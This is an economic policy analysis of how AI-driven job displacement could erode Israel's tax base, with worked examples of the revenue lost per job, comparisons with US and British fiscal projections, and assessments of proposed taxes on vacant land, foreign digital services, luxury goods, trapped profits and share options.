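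Abramzon's team expected the tax base to shrink as the labor share fell. In this example the labor share falls but tax revenue rises, because the new profits come from foreign customers and Israel taxes them. If a bank replaced its clerks with foreign AI, the labor share would also fall, but the state would lose revenue. A lower labor share is therefore evidence of the danger they described only if the share is still lower after excluding Nvidia and similar companies.

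### Why tax receipts rose in 2026

From January to September 2026 the state collected 443.7 billion shekels in tax, 13.3% more than in the same months of 2025, NEWSru.co.il reported. Lior puts October's tax receipts at 44.6 billion. The ministry raised its revenue forecast during the year, and in November officials told the Knesset Finance Committee that they expected 567.4 billion for 2026, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel’s Tax Burden Hits Highest Level In At Least Two Decades* (2026). That leaves about 79 billion for November and December combined, but receipts have averaged nearly 49 billion a month so far, so the final total could well be higher.

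Part of the increase comes from higher taxes. Taxes now amount to 25.5% of national output, the most in at least 20 years, and officials told the committee that tax rises in recent years had brought in a significant share of the revenue. In October, tax receipts were 8% higher than a year earlier after adjusting for inflation, but only 4% higher when changes in the law and one-off payments are also excluded. October's receipts also included some payments that the autumn holidays had delayed from September.

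Another part of the increase comes from an accounting change. In 2025 all purchase tax revenue went to the Compensation Fund, which pays for war damage, but in 2026 only a quarter goes there, according to Globes' *Israel’s fiscal deficit widens* (2026). The rest now counts as ordinary revenue, which raises reported receipts without raising the tax buyers pay. This may help explain why receipts rose by about 13% in the budget figures but by only 8% after inflation over the first ten months.

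The economy was also recovering from war. Lior told Xinhua that consumer spending and tax revenue had risen after the war with Iran, which lasted from late February until a ceasefire in early April (*Israel's budget deficit falls to 3.2 pct*, 2026). Katz adds that reservists spent some of their army pay, so part of it returned to the state as consumption taxes. That revenue was hardly new income, because the state had paid out the money itself.

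Tax revenue would have risen faster in 2026 without the windfalls of that year and the year before. The tax on the sale of Wiz, about $2.5 billion or some 7.5 billion shekels, will not recur. But the windfall in 2025 was larger. Lior reports that the Tax Authority collected 17.5 billion shekels that year from trapped profits, after a reform put pressure on companies to pay them out. Some of the money from trapped profits may come in every year, however, and Globes lists that reform among the reasons for the high receipts of 2026, along with a crackdown on fictitious invoices.

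Some of the strength in tax receipts is real. They are about 16% above their long-term trend, and even October's adjusted figure shows growth. These numbers would be hard to explain if AI had already seriously damaged Israel's tax base. But Abramzon's team was warning about the short and medium term, and AI can raise revenue before it reduces it. Companies around the world have to buy chips before they can replace anyone with AI, and Israel taxes part of the profit from those chips. The savings on staff come later, as employers learn to use the technology, and most Israeli firms had not started doing so in 2025.

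The first signs of such damage would probably appear in the tax that employers withhold from wages. In October, withholding from wages and other sources brought in 15.2 billion shekels, about a third of all the tax the state collected. Over the first ten months of the year, direct taxes rose by 11% after inflation and indirect taxes, such as VAT, by 4%. But direct taxes include the taxes on Nvidia's profits and the Wiz sale as well as income tax on salaries, so strong growth in the total could hide weakening salaries. Officials would learn more from the tax withheld by software companies and banks, adjusted for changes in the law. If that fell while total direct taxes kept rising, the tax on Nvidia's profits could be masking a loss of the kind the ministry fears.

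## How much revenue AI could cost Israel

When AI replaces an employee in Israel, how much revenue the state loses depends mainly on where the employer's saving goes. In a simple example, the state loses about a sixth of what the job cost if an Israeli company keeps the saving as profit, and about a third if the saving leaves the country. Most projections for the United States and Britain look less alarming, partly because they assume that the income from AI stays in the country.

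### One job and one AI service

As an illustration, suppose an Israeli company spends 100 on an employee, and the state collects 35 of that in income tax, national insurance and health contributions. A foreign AI service then does the same work for 20. The company saves 80, and if it keeps the money as profit, company tax at 23% brings in 18.4. The state used to collect 35, so it loses 16.6.

The general formula is

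loss = t × W − s × p × (W − A)

Here W is the cost of the job, A is the price of the AI service, t is the share of the job's cost that the state collects, p is the tax rate on profits, and s is the share of the saving that becomes taxable profit in Israel. The loss is 16.6 if s is 1, 25.8 if the company books half the saving abroad, and the full 35 if it books all of it abroad.

Cheaper AI does not close the gap by itself. Even if the service were free, the company would save 100 and pay 23 in tax, and the state would still be 12 short.

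The 35% is an assumption, and the state's actual share of labor costs rises with pay. When an employee earns 35,000 shekels a month, the employer spends 37,400 and the state collects roughly 14,000 of that, or 38%, including employer and employee contributions. When an employee earns 12,000, the state collects about 2,500 of 12,700, or 20%. A rate of 35% fits someone who earns nearly 30,000 shekels a month, such as a software engineer.

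At 20%, replacing a modestly paid clerk with AI costs the state only 1.6 if the bank keeps the saving in Israel as profit and pays the ordinary tax rate on it. If the saving goes abroad, the state loses 20.

### Who keeps the saving

The effect on state revenue depends on the kind of company that replaces a worker with AI. In every case in this table, the job cost 100, the state collected 35 from it, and the AI service costs 20.

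| Who keeps the saving of 80 | Tax afterwards | Change for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli company that retains it | 18.4 | −16.6 |
| Israeli owner who receives it as a dividend, at 30% | 36.9 | +1.9 |
| Large multinational that pays the 15% minimum in Israel | 12.0 | −23.0 |
| Technology company with a 12% rate | 9.6 | −25.4 |
| Technology company with a 7.5% rate | 6.0 | −29.0 |
| Company that books it abroad | 0 | −35.0 |
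| Foreign parent of a cost-plus R&D center | 0.5 | −36.8 |

As in the earlier example, the gap almost disappears if the company pays out all its profits. The Jerusalem Post reports a total tax on distributed profits of 42.25% to 49.95%, depending on the owner. On a saving of 80, the state would collect between 33.8 and 40, compared with 35 from the employee. Some companies that keep past profits instead of distributing them owe a 2% surtax, which would raise about 1.2 a year here. Foreign shareholders may owe less than Israeli ones, because tax treaties can limit the tax on their dividends.

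High-tech companies pay a reduced tax rate on profits from intellectual property. According to DLA Piper's *Tax Law in Israel*, the rate for qualifying companies is 12%, or 7.5% in preferential zones. Their engineers are among the most heavily taxed employees in the country, so each job lost in high-tech, the industry the state relies on most, costs it more revenue than a job lost elsewhere. The Knesset has limited this loss for the biggest groups with a domestic top-up tax. According to PwC's *Taxes on corporate income*, the tax applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros, starting with the 2026 tax year.

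### The cost-plus R&D center

When a cost-plus center replaces an employee with AI, Israel gets no share of the saving. With a 10% markup, a center whose employee costs 100 reports a profit of 10 and pays 2.3 in company tax. Together with the 35 from the employee, the state collects 37.3. When the AI service replaces the employee, the center's costs drop to 20, its profit to 2 and its company tax to 0.46, so the state loses about 36.8. If the parent company buys the AI service itself, the state loses all 37.3.

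To make up this loss, the Tax Authority would have to abandon the cost-plus method and claim a share of what the research earns worldwide, which the parent company and other countries would resist. Negotiating a better markup would not work, because collecting 37.3 from a center that spends 20 would require a markup of about 810%.

If the multinational instead keeps its engineers and gives them AI, the center's costs rise to 120 and the state collects 37.8, slightly more than before.

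### Spending, benefits and the next job

The state also loses VAT when a salary disappears. The employee in the example took home 65. If they spent 39 of that on goods and services that carry the 18% VAT, about 5.9 of it went to the state. When the company keeps its extra profit and nobody spends it, the state's loss grows from 16.6 to 22.5. Dividends would bring back some of the VAT, but wealthy owners tend to save a larger share of their income than employees do.

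The state also pays unemployment benefits. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) estimates from 2019 data that each additional percentage point of unemployment costs Israel about 0.08% of GDP in benefits. The comparable cost is 0.27% in Germany and 0.04% in the United States. A former holder of Abramzon's post led the team that wrote the paper.

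If labor costs make up about 60% of GDP, that is roughly 13 for every 100 of labor cost. The first-year loss in the example would then be about 36, even though the profit stayed in Israel. The cost would be lower for a highly paid engineer, whose benefits replace a smaller part of the salary, and would end when the benefits run out.

A new job can reverse much of the loss. If the engineer finds work that costs an employer 60, and the state's share falls to 28% because the pay is lower, the state collects 16.8, just enough to cover the original gap of 16.6. But full recovery may take a long time. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues cite Finance Ministry research on mass layoffs in Israel between 1999 and 2009, which found lasting income losses, especially among older and better-paid workers.

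### How high an AI tax would have to be

Growth could also close the gap if the company made another 72 in taxable profit, because 23% of 72 is about 16.6. Together with the 80 it has already saved, its profit would have to rise by 152. Replacing a job that cost 100 cannot save that much, so the company would have to sell more.

If the state instead tried to recover the 16.6 by taxing the AI service, it would need a rate of 83%, since the company spends only 20 on it. Businesses can normally deduct such a tax from their profits, which lowers their company tax. The rate would then have to be about 108%:

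16.6 / (20 × (1 − 0.23)) ≈ 1.08

Even at these rates, the company would pay only about 37 or 42 for work that used to cost 100, so the tax would not save the job. But the company would have a strong reason to avoid the tax, and if it did so on half of its AI use, the state would have to double the rate.

The rates are so high because the tax base is so narrow. The state used to tax 100 in wages and would now try to replace the lost revenue with a tax on 20. The more successful the technology is, the smaller this base becomes. If the price of the service fell to 5, the revenue gap would shrink to about 13, but the rate needed to close it would rise to 263%.

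A broad tax needs a much lower rate than a tax on AI services to raise the same amount. Imagine an economy with 100 jobs that cost 100 each, in which AI replaces five. The total revenue gap is 83, and the five AI services cost a total of 100. A tax on the services would again need a rate of 83%. A tax on the remaining wages and the new profits, which add up to 9,900, would need a rate of about 0.84%. Since the waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, the broad tax would cause far less waste.

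A 10% tax on AI, about the most that the main economic models justify for reasons other than replacing lost revenue, would raise 1.5 after the deduction, less than a tenth of the revenue gap. This supports the ministry's advice against an AI tax if the tax is meant to fill that gap.

A tax on mediocre technology, such as the 1,000-shekel service in the earlier example, could still protect revenue, but only by keeping the employee in work, because the tax itself would then raise nothing.

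### Four scenarios for the United States

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks beyond a single job and estimates US government debt in four scenarios where AI makes the whole economy grow. It starts from Congressional Budget Office projections, in which debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, and adds faster growth in productivity, meaning output from the same labor and capital.

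| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

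When everyone gains, GDP is about 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. Debt ends up 39 points below the baseline, but only 2 of those come from tax revenue growing faster than the economy. Another 30 come from government spending growing more slowly, for instance because pensions rise with prices rather than wages once people retire. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending lag behind GDP for three decades, since much of it has historically kept pace.

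If all the gains go to the top fifth, debt falls further, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9% instead of 20.6%. So greater inequality improves the budget as long as the people who gain pay high taxes. The same would happen in Israel if the gains went to well-paid employees.

In the third scenario, unemployment rises by one percentage point and another one percent of adults leave the labor force. These job losses look harmless to the budget only because Dynan and colleagues assume that the people still working make up for the lost work. If they did not, GDP would be lower and debt would fall less.

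In the fourth scenario, the economy grows 35% larger than it would have without the additional AI, twice the gain in the others, yet debt is no lower than in the second. The reason is a tax rate of only 15% on the new capital income. Dynan and colleagues built this figure in steps:

- New investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile face a rate of about 10%.
- Older assets and exceptional profits face 28%, which combines the 21% company tax with an estimated 9% on capital gains.
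- An even mix of the two gives 19%, and an allowance for tax evasion lowers it to 15%.

If the state taxed this income at 25.9% instead, debt would be 94 points below the baseline rather than 49, and lower than it is today.

Debt falls as much in the second scenario, where nobody loses a job, as it does when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the rich. But the Tax Policy Center took the results to mean that debt falls most when jobs are lost this way. The fourth scenario shows that low taxes on capital can cancel out the fiscal benefit of an enormous rise in output.

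### Other projections

Economists at the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found a similar effect over a shorter period. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarizes their estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its current share of income. In their slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

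Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimated that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the yearly US deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. More than half of that improvement could disappear, because income would shift to capital, displaced workers would need support, and interest rates and defense spending might rise. AI might also help people live longer and so draw pensions for more years.

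Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), modeled the effect of a falling labor share alone in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76 while GDP itself stays the same, and tax revenue drops by nearly 4% of GDP. The OBR estimates that the state takes 46% of wages and 27% of profits, so moving 20 points of GDP from wages to profits costs it 20 × 0.19, or 3.8 points. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, but without a bill for the AI. The OBR says a fall this large is at the upper end of what researchers have considered, and its main projection assumes no change in the labor share.

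Price and Suresh (2026), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, were more pessimistic. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, they concluded that US company tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labor. In the Israeli example, the rate would also have to nearly double, from 23% to 44% of the saving of 80, for the state to collect 35. Price and Suresh also considered AI so cheap and widely available that competition wipes out the profits. In the Israeli example, a bank might then have to pass the whole 80 on to its customers, and the state would collect no company tax on it. The state could still recover some revenue when those customers spent the money elsewhere and created wages and profits there.

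In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues at the Windfall Trust simulated six scenarios for an average rich country, allowing for income that moves abroad. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranged from roughly unchanged to 15% lower. When they included support for displaced workers, the worst result was a loss of 28%. They present these results as a way to explore assumptions, not as predictions.

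ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from an American technology policy institute, disputes the premise. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers will find other work. The Yale estimate supports part of this argument, since it shows US revenue growing even as the labor share falls. But in both analyses, the country that loses the wages also gains the profits.

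### What applies to a country that imports its AI

The American results on growth apply least well to Israel. Dynan and colleagues left out international trade and the effects on other countries, an omission that matters less for the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. Israel would gain from higher productivity in the businesses that use AI, but Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues warn that companies based elsewhere may collect the profits.

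Higher interest rates could make this worse. In the American scenarios, faster growth pushes rates up, but the higher output more than offsets the added interest cost. If AI raised interest rates around the world, Israel would pay more on its debt whether or not its own economy had grown.

Israel's tax on capital is also higher than the 15% that Dynan and colleagues assume for the United States. Israel takes 23% of ordinary retained profits and about twice that once the owners receive them. An Israeli version of the fourth scenario would therefore bring in more tax, if Israelis owned the capital and took the profits out of their companies. But RAND's warning that losing highly paid jobs would reduce tax revenue the most does apply to Israel.

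In one of the few calculations that include Israel, Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues estimated how much extra growth a country would need to pay for higher unemployment benefits. By their method, a rise of 10 percentage points in unemployment would cost Israel 0.8% of GDP. An extra 0.08 percentage points of growth a year would cover that cost after a decade. That is less than the 0.1 points in the most cautious forecast they cite.

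But the paper counts 1% more GDP as revenue worth 1% of GDP. Israel's taxes come to about a quarter of GDP, so the growth needed is roughly four times as high, about 0.3 percentage points a year. Under the cautious forecast, the extra revenue would cover unemployment benefits for a rise in unemployment of about 3 percentage points, rather than 12. This still leaves out the taxes that the unemployed would have paid.

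The worked example gives a rough idea of that missing amount. Suppose AI replaces work that costs employers 5% of Israel's GDP, or about 110 billion shekels a year, the AI services cost a fifth as much, and the displaced workers find no other jobs. The average tax on that work might be from 25% to 35%, depending on who loses their job.

| Where the saving goes | Yearly loss if the state took 25% of the labor cost | Yearly loss if it took 35% |
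|---|---|---|
| Israeli companies retain it and pay 23% | 7 billion shekels | 18 billion |
| It all goes abroad | 28 billion | 39 billion |

The smaller losses equal 1% to 3% of the tax Israel expects to collect in 2026, and the larger ones equal 5% to 7%. If tax revenue otherwise grew in line with output, an economy 3% larger would cover even the 18 billion loss. The economy would grow that much within a decade in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario. The 5% growth in that scenario would just about cover a loss of 28 billion, but not one of 39 billion. Israel is less likely to grow that much if the savings from AI go to companies in other countries.

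## The taxes the paper prefers and what has become of them

Abramzon's team wanted to make up for lost wage tax revenue with a tax on vacant land, VAT on digital services from abroad, higher taxes on luxury goods, and more pressure on companies to pay out trapped profits. By the end of November 2026 none of the new taxes had become law, although Israel had been pressing companies to distribute profits since 2025.

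| Tax | Reported revenue per year | Who mainly bears it | Income from AI that it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant land | 2 to 9.5 billion shekels | People who own vacant land when the tax arrives | Hardly any |
| Digital services from abroad | 0.5 billion | Households that subscribe | Households' payments for foreign AI |
| Luxury goods | No reported estimate | Buyers | Profits that owners spend on such goods in Israel |
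| Trapped profits | 17.5 billion in 2025 | Owners of Israeli companies | Profits that Israeli companies save up |

### A yearly tax on vacant land

Israel abolished its tax on vacant land about 25 years ago. In December 2025 the cabinet voted to bring it back as part of the 2026 budget. According to Bloomberg's *Israeli Cabinet Backs Budget Heavy on Defense Spending, Tax Cuts* (2025), new levies on landowners and banks would help pay for defense and for relief to middle-class workers. The law firm S. Horowitz's *TAX NEWSFLASH* (2025) gives the land tax rate as 1.5%, so the owner of a building plot worth 2 million shekels would pay 30,000 shekels a year until somebody built on it.

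Current owners bear nearly all of such a tax, because buyers subtract the future tax bills from their offers. If buyers expect a plot to stand empty for another ten years, a 1.5% tax lowers its price today by roughly 14%, so the owner cannot avoid the loss by selling. The price of a plot that is ready for construction hardly changes.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, noted in 2020 that taxes on land and buildings generally distort the economy less than other taxes, though it also wanted Israel to reform its existing ones. A tax on vacant land can still be unfair to a builder who waits years for a permit and pays for a delay the authorities caused. Ynetnews reported at the start of 2026 that contractors and economists strongly opposed reviving Israel's vacant land tax.

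Estimates of the land tax's revenue vary widely. Globes' *New tax plans target tech employees and pensions* (2026) gives a ministry estimate of 9.5 billion shekels a year once the tax is fully in force, and Globes' *Finance Minister on 2026 budget* gives 8 billion a year. Globes' *Tax brackets reform to benefit higher earners* gives 8 billion over four years, and ynetnews gives 5 billion. In November 2026 the Tax Authority expected 10 billion a year from the land tax and faster VAT collection together, of which about 7.5 billion was VAT, leaving about 2.5 billion for the land tax.

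At a rate of 1.5%, raising 9.5 billion shekels requires taxable land worth more than 630 billion, while raising 2.5 billion requires about 170 billion. A gradual start and exemptions, such as the one lawmakers added for agricultural land, may explain part of the gap. The tax is also meant to encourage construction, which would leave less vacant land to tax.

Shay Aharonovich, the director of the Tax Authority, blames the war for the failure of the 2026 proposal. He told the business site CTech that it had reached the Knesset Finance Committee when the government had to cut down the Economic Arrangements bill, the package of reforms that accompanies a budget. Globes reports political opposition, including from within the coalition. The tax could pass in a calmer year if the war was the main obstacle, but if the coalition was, a similar one would probably block it again. The bill allowed wider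 income tax brackets only if the land tax passed, but even this offer of a popular tax cut was not enough.

Aharonovich still wants the tax. According to Globes' *Tax chief* (2026), he told a conference of builders that "anyone holding such land should pay a form of wealth tax," and presented it as an alternative to raising VAT, company tax or the top rates of income tax. The Jerusalem Post's *An extra NIS 10B* reported on November 11 that the tax was at the top of his agenda, now at a rate of 1.5% to 2.5%.

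The tax has one advantage as a response to AI. If a bank replaces its clerks with software, the owner of an empty field near Hadera owes as much as before. But the state collects nothing extra from the bank. The revenue isn't completely safe either, because the price of building land depends on what people can pay for homes. If many well-paid engineers lost their jobs, land around Tel Aviv would lose value. And a developer who put a data center on a vacant plot would stop paying the tax.

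### The "Netflix tax"

The "Netflix tax" is ordinary VAT that foreign companies would have to charge Israeli consumers and pass on to the Tax Authority. Israeli streaming services already have to do this, which puts them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that don't. That is a good reason for the change whether or not AI causes job losses.

A similar proposal in 2023 was estimated to raise 500 million shekels a year, Globes reports. At the 17% VAT rate then in force, that implies Israelis were spending almost 3 billion shekels a year on such services, or about 300 per person. The figure may well be higher now that people also pay for chatbots. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 60 shekels, so VAT would add about 11. A million subscribers would bring the state about 130 million shekels a year.

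Israeli buyers would bear most of this tax, as they would with a tax on imported AI. Subscription prices are the same for everyone, so the tax would take a larger share of a small income than of a large one.

This is the only tax on the list that applies directly to foreign AI, but it misses the purchases that worry the ministry most, because businesses can generally reclaim VAT. The state would recover some revenue when AI replaces services that households buy, such as tutoring, but none when it replaces companies' employees.

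Globes notes that American opposition is possible, because it has happened before. Israel would have a better defense than the European countries that President Trump threatened with tariffs. Their digital services taxes apply mainly to very large technology companies, whereas VAT applies to Israeli and American sellers at the same rate. But Washington might not accept that distinction, and 500 million shekels is not much to risk a trade dispute for.

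### Luxury goods and the cost to poorer households

The proposal on luxury goods is the vaguest of the four. NEWSru.co.il mentions higher taxes on their consumption, but the reports don't specify which goods, and the revenue depends heavily on that choice. If a 50,000-shekel watch is taxed at 20%, a buyer saves 10,000 shekels by buying it in Zurich instead. Buying a car abroad doesn't avoid the tax in the same way, because the owner has to register it in Israel.

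Israel already taxes cars heavily, but lawmakers can soften even an existing tax, as they recently did for electric cars. Ynetnews reported that the tax on these cars would rise to 48%, less than planned, after opposition in the Knesset Finance Committee. Supporters of the compromise said it would help affordable models. A list of luxury goods would lead to the same bargaining over every item.

This tax would apply to little of the income from AI. In the earlier example, a company saved 80 by replacing an employee, and an Israeli owner who received the profit as a dividend kept about 43 after tax. If the owner spent a tenth of that on goods with a 20% luxury tax, the state would collect another 0.7. If the company kept the profit, the luxury tax would raise nothing.

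Luxury taxes avoid one common objection to taxing consumption, that it hits poorer households harder. The objection is strongest against ending the VAT exemption for fruit and vegetables, which officials were discussing again in November. The Jerusalem Post observed that this would raise prices and mainly hurt families already struggling, but the OECD counted ending VAT exemptions among the measures that do least damage to growth.

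Both can be right. Suppose one family has 8,000 shekels a month and spends 700 on fruit and vegetables, while another has 30,000 and spends 1,500. At 18%, the poorer family would pay 126 shekels in VAT, or 1.6% of its income, and the richer one 270, or 0.9%. The exemption therefore saves the richer family more than twice as much. If the state ended it and sent each family 150 shekels a month, the poorer family would be 24 shekels better off and the state would still keep 96. The weak point is trust, because a later government could cut the payment and keep the tax.

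The press accounts of the paper contain no promise of such a payment. The closest thing to an official reply is Aharonovich's preference for taxing vacant land over raising the general VAT rate.

### Making companies pay out trapped profits

In its draft measures for the 2025 budget, the ministry proposed taxes on trapped profits and advanced study funds, along with other steps that Globes' *Treasury unveils new taxes worth NIS 40b for 2025 budget* described as drastic. The rules on trapped profits took effect, and in November 2026 the ministry was again considering abolishing the tax benefits for the study funds.

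Even a 2% surtax on undistributed profits can easily change an owner's decision about when to take the profits out. Suppose a company holds a million shekels of old profits and earns 5% a year on them. If dividends are taxed at 30%, the company's earnings at 23% and the owner's own investments at 25%, then without the surtax, waiting a year to take the money leaves the owner only about 700 shekels better off. The surtax costs the company 20,000 shekels, of which 14,000 would have reached the owner after dividend tax.

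But owners had other reasons to wait. Some may have hoped for a lower tax rate, or planned to live abroad by the time they took the money. Others may have been saving to buy a competitor or get through a bad year. Where the surtax applies, it makes all these plans more expensive, including the useful ones. This is the main economic objection to the surtax, and it matters for a ministry that also wants companies to invest in AI.

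The 17.5 billion shekels collected in 2025 are a poor guide to later years, because part of that revenue was tax that owners would have paid later anyway. Suppose companies hold 100 billion shekels of old profits and pay them out evenly over three years. At a 30% tax, the state collects 10 billion a year for those three years, and after that it can tax only new profits.

Of the four taxes, this one best fits the ministry's warning about AI. In the earlier example, the state recovered all the tax it had lost on the employee's wages if an Israeli owner took the saving as a dividend, but only about half if the company kept it. But the state cannot use the rules to tax profits that a multinational books abroad, which cost it the most revenue.

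### Keeping companies and their software in Israel

In October the Tax Authority was promoting a plan that deals with those profits. In *הלקח מוויז* ("The lesson of Wiz", 2026), Levi-Weinrib describes an arrangement for high-tech companies that move intellectual property to the United States, as often happens after an American company buys an Israeli one. The move can now trigger a tax bill of billions of shekels. Under the plan, the company could share the intellectual property between Israel and another country and agree on its tax with the authority in advance.

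The state would give up revenue now for revenue later. Say a company's software is worth 10 billion shekels and earns a billion a year. Taxing the whole transfer at 23% would bring in 2.3 billion at once. If 40% of the software stayed in Israel, the state would forgo 920 million of that and could tax 400 million of profit each year. At 15%, it would collect 60 million a year and need about 15 years to recover the 920 million.

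The plan therefore benefits the state mainly if it changes what companies do. Founders who fear a huge tax bill may register their software in Delaware from the start, and then Israel gets neither the one-time tax nor the yearly one. If the arrangement persuades enough of them to keep their software in Israel, the state could collect more tax overall, even on these terms. It could lose revenue if companies that would have stayed and paid in full now ask for the arrangement.

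Under the global minimum tax, a rate below 15% would not help a large multinational, because a top-up tax would cancel the discount. Israel has to attract these companies in other ways, such as research credits, good infrastructure and skilled staff.

The minimum tax could bring the treasury about 10 billion more shekels a year from Nvidia, if Katz is right that the company pays 7.5% and if the top-up applies in full. That would double the company's tax and raise more than even the highest estimate for taxing vacant land. The real amount could be lower, because the rules exclude an amount of profit based on wages and equipment, and Israel may return part of the money through research credits.

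### Whether to raise taxes at all

The experts in Zagrizak's July article had considered raising company tax as well as taxes on capital, but Abramzon's team supported only higher taxes on capital.

Sapir raised a more basic objection in November, in an article whose subtitle asks whether a heavier tax burden is the solution. His point that AI affects state revenue only indirectly gives the question some force, because the government has time to see whether the losses appear. Taxes were also unusually high in 2026, and receipts were strong.

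Aharonovich argued for more revenue mostly because of the war. He said the state would need about 40 billion shekels for the coming year beyond the existing budget base and the revenue expected from growth, and could borrow more, cut services or raise revenue to cover it. He said the defense budget had at least doubled since before October 7, 2023, and no government would shrink it. Debt has risen from about 60% of GDP to 68.5%. The Bank of Israel's *The Public Sector and Its Financing* estimates the cost of the war at 350 billion shekels and considers the planned deficits too high to bring the debt ratio down.

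These are stronger reasons for higher taxes in 2027 than AI's effect on Israel's revenue so far. They also create a problem for Abramzon's plan, because if the government introduces a land tax in 2027 and spends the money on defense, that money cannot replace wage-tax revenue lost in 2030.

Some revenue could come from better enforcement instead of new taxes. Aharonovich thinks the state could collect another 7 to 8 billion shekels a year from the black economy. AI may help. According to CTech's *Israel to scan every tax return with AI*, the Tax Authority examines roughly 4% of returns and wants to use AI to review almost all of them. Its tools have already helped identify discrepancies of 20 billion shekels. The tax collected would be less than that, since some discrepancies will have innocent explanations and the state can take only part of the rest.

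### The dispute over share options

A separate plan to tax high-tech workers' share options caused more controversy than the paper did. Aharonovich, Abramzon and the budget commissioner, Maharan Frozenfar, led the team behind the plan. Employees who leave their options with a trustee for 24 months generally pay 25% on the gain, while those who sell early can pay up to 62%, including national insurance and health contributions. One person told Globes in August that an employee could make 100 million shekels and pay only 25%.

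Modi Shafrir, a strategist at Bank Hapoalim, estimated that options held by Israeli tech employees were worth about 150 billion shekels at the end of 2025, not counting private companies. If employees cashed in a tenth of that in one year and paid 25% tax, the state would collect 3.75 billion shekels. Officials hoped for a wave of early payments like the one that followed the reform of trapped profits.

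By October the proposal was to tax gains at 30% instead of 25% if employees did not exercise their options at the end of the vesting period, when they are first allowed to use them. An employee with a gain of a million shekels could pay 250,000 in tax at once and reinvest the other 750,000, or wait and pay 30% on the whole gain later. If both investments grow at the same rate and gains on the reinvested money are taxed at 25%, waiting leaves the employee with more only if the shares rise by more than about 36%. Many employees would probably sell sooner.

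Smotrich called the idea a mistake that would harm the economy and said "there is no need to hike taxes". According to Globes' *Smotrich opposes plan to hike tax on tech workers' options* (2026), his "veto" had no practical force because the October 27 election was two weeks away and he might not hold the finance portfolio afterwards. His statement still shows how hard it may be to turn staff advice into law, since his own chief economist had just recommended raising several taxes.

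The high-tech industry objected that higher taxes would cause severe harm when workers were already leaving the country in large numbers. Doron Mutai, a lawyer at Pearl Cohen, said the plan would be a "double-edged sword" if its purpose was simply to collect more from working people. The industry's objection resembles the ministry's own argument against a dedicated AI tax, which is that Israel should not burden the companies it depends on for growth.

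Yet a tax on options would reach some income from AI that a land tax misses. If a chip designer's shares rise because the world is buying AI, its engineers gain through their options, and the state taxes that gain. If a software company lays off half its programmers and its shares rise, the remaining employees gain in the same way. The risk is that companies and employees with such gains can move abroad more easily than the owner of a vacant plot.

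### The 40 billion shekel plan

The same three officials were also preparing a much larger tax plan for the next government. In June The Jerusalem Post reported that Frozenfar and Abramzon had told Aharonovich to prepare a plan to raise revenue before the election. By November they were working as a "Committee of Three", with eight teams under them. They had set it up themselves, without a cabinet decision or a minister's instruction. Some officials privately considered part of the proposals fantasies that would never win political approval.

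Lior reported on November 25 that the full plan would raise about 2% of GDP, or 40 billion shekels a year. Its most attractive element is an income tax cut for the middle class. The 31% bracket would begin at a higher monthly income than it does now, 19,000 shekels. In return, the plan would reduce tax credits for parents and benefits for residents of more than 400 communities, including some West Bank settlements near central Israel.

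For some families the tax cut would not make up for the lost credit points. Each point saves a taxpayer 242 shekels a month. If the 31% bracket now begins at about 16,000 shekels and the rate below it is 20%, moving the threshold to 19,000 saves at most 330 a month. A parent who saves 330 but loses two credit points, worth 484, pays 154 more a month. The Yeshiva World's *TAX SQUEEZE* warned that large families, many of them Haredi, would be hit hardest, so political trouble is likely if the next coalition needs Haredi parties.

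Only one of the paper's new taxes, the tax on vacant land, seems likely to be in this plan. The Yeshiva World's summary includes changes to real estate taxation, and Aharonovich had put the vacant-land tax at the top of his agenda two weeks earlier. The plan's headline measures do not include the "Netflix tax", the levy on data centers, or the taxes on luxury goods and trapped profits. The wider income tax brackets match the team's preference for taxing things other than work, but the smaller credits for working parents go against it.

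The plan also seems to need almost everything on the officials' list to reach 40 billion. Abolishing all the parents' credits would bring in about 14.5 billion, and ending every local benefit 2.8 billion. Faster VAT collection might add 7.5 billion, taxing rent from the first shekel 1 billion, and taxing vacant land, on the highest estimate, 9.5 billion. That comes to about 35 billion, before subtracting the cost of the income tax cut. If the land tax raises only 2.5 billion, the total falls to about 28 billion.

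The newest proposal would help close that gap. On November 28 Lior reported that senior ministry officials had drafted a bill to end the tax benefits of advanced study funds, popular savings plans to which employers contribute. Employers would instead add their contributions to salaries or pay them into an ordinary taxable savings account, and the ministry expected billions of shekels in revenue. The bill fits Abramzon's earlier call for smaller tax breaks for savers. But employees, including those on ordinary salaries, would pay for it, and it would not tax the profits of a company that had replaced them with AI.

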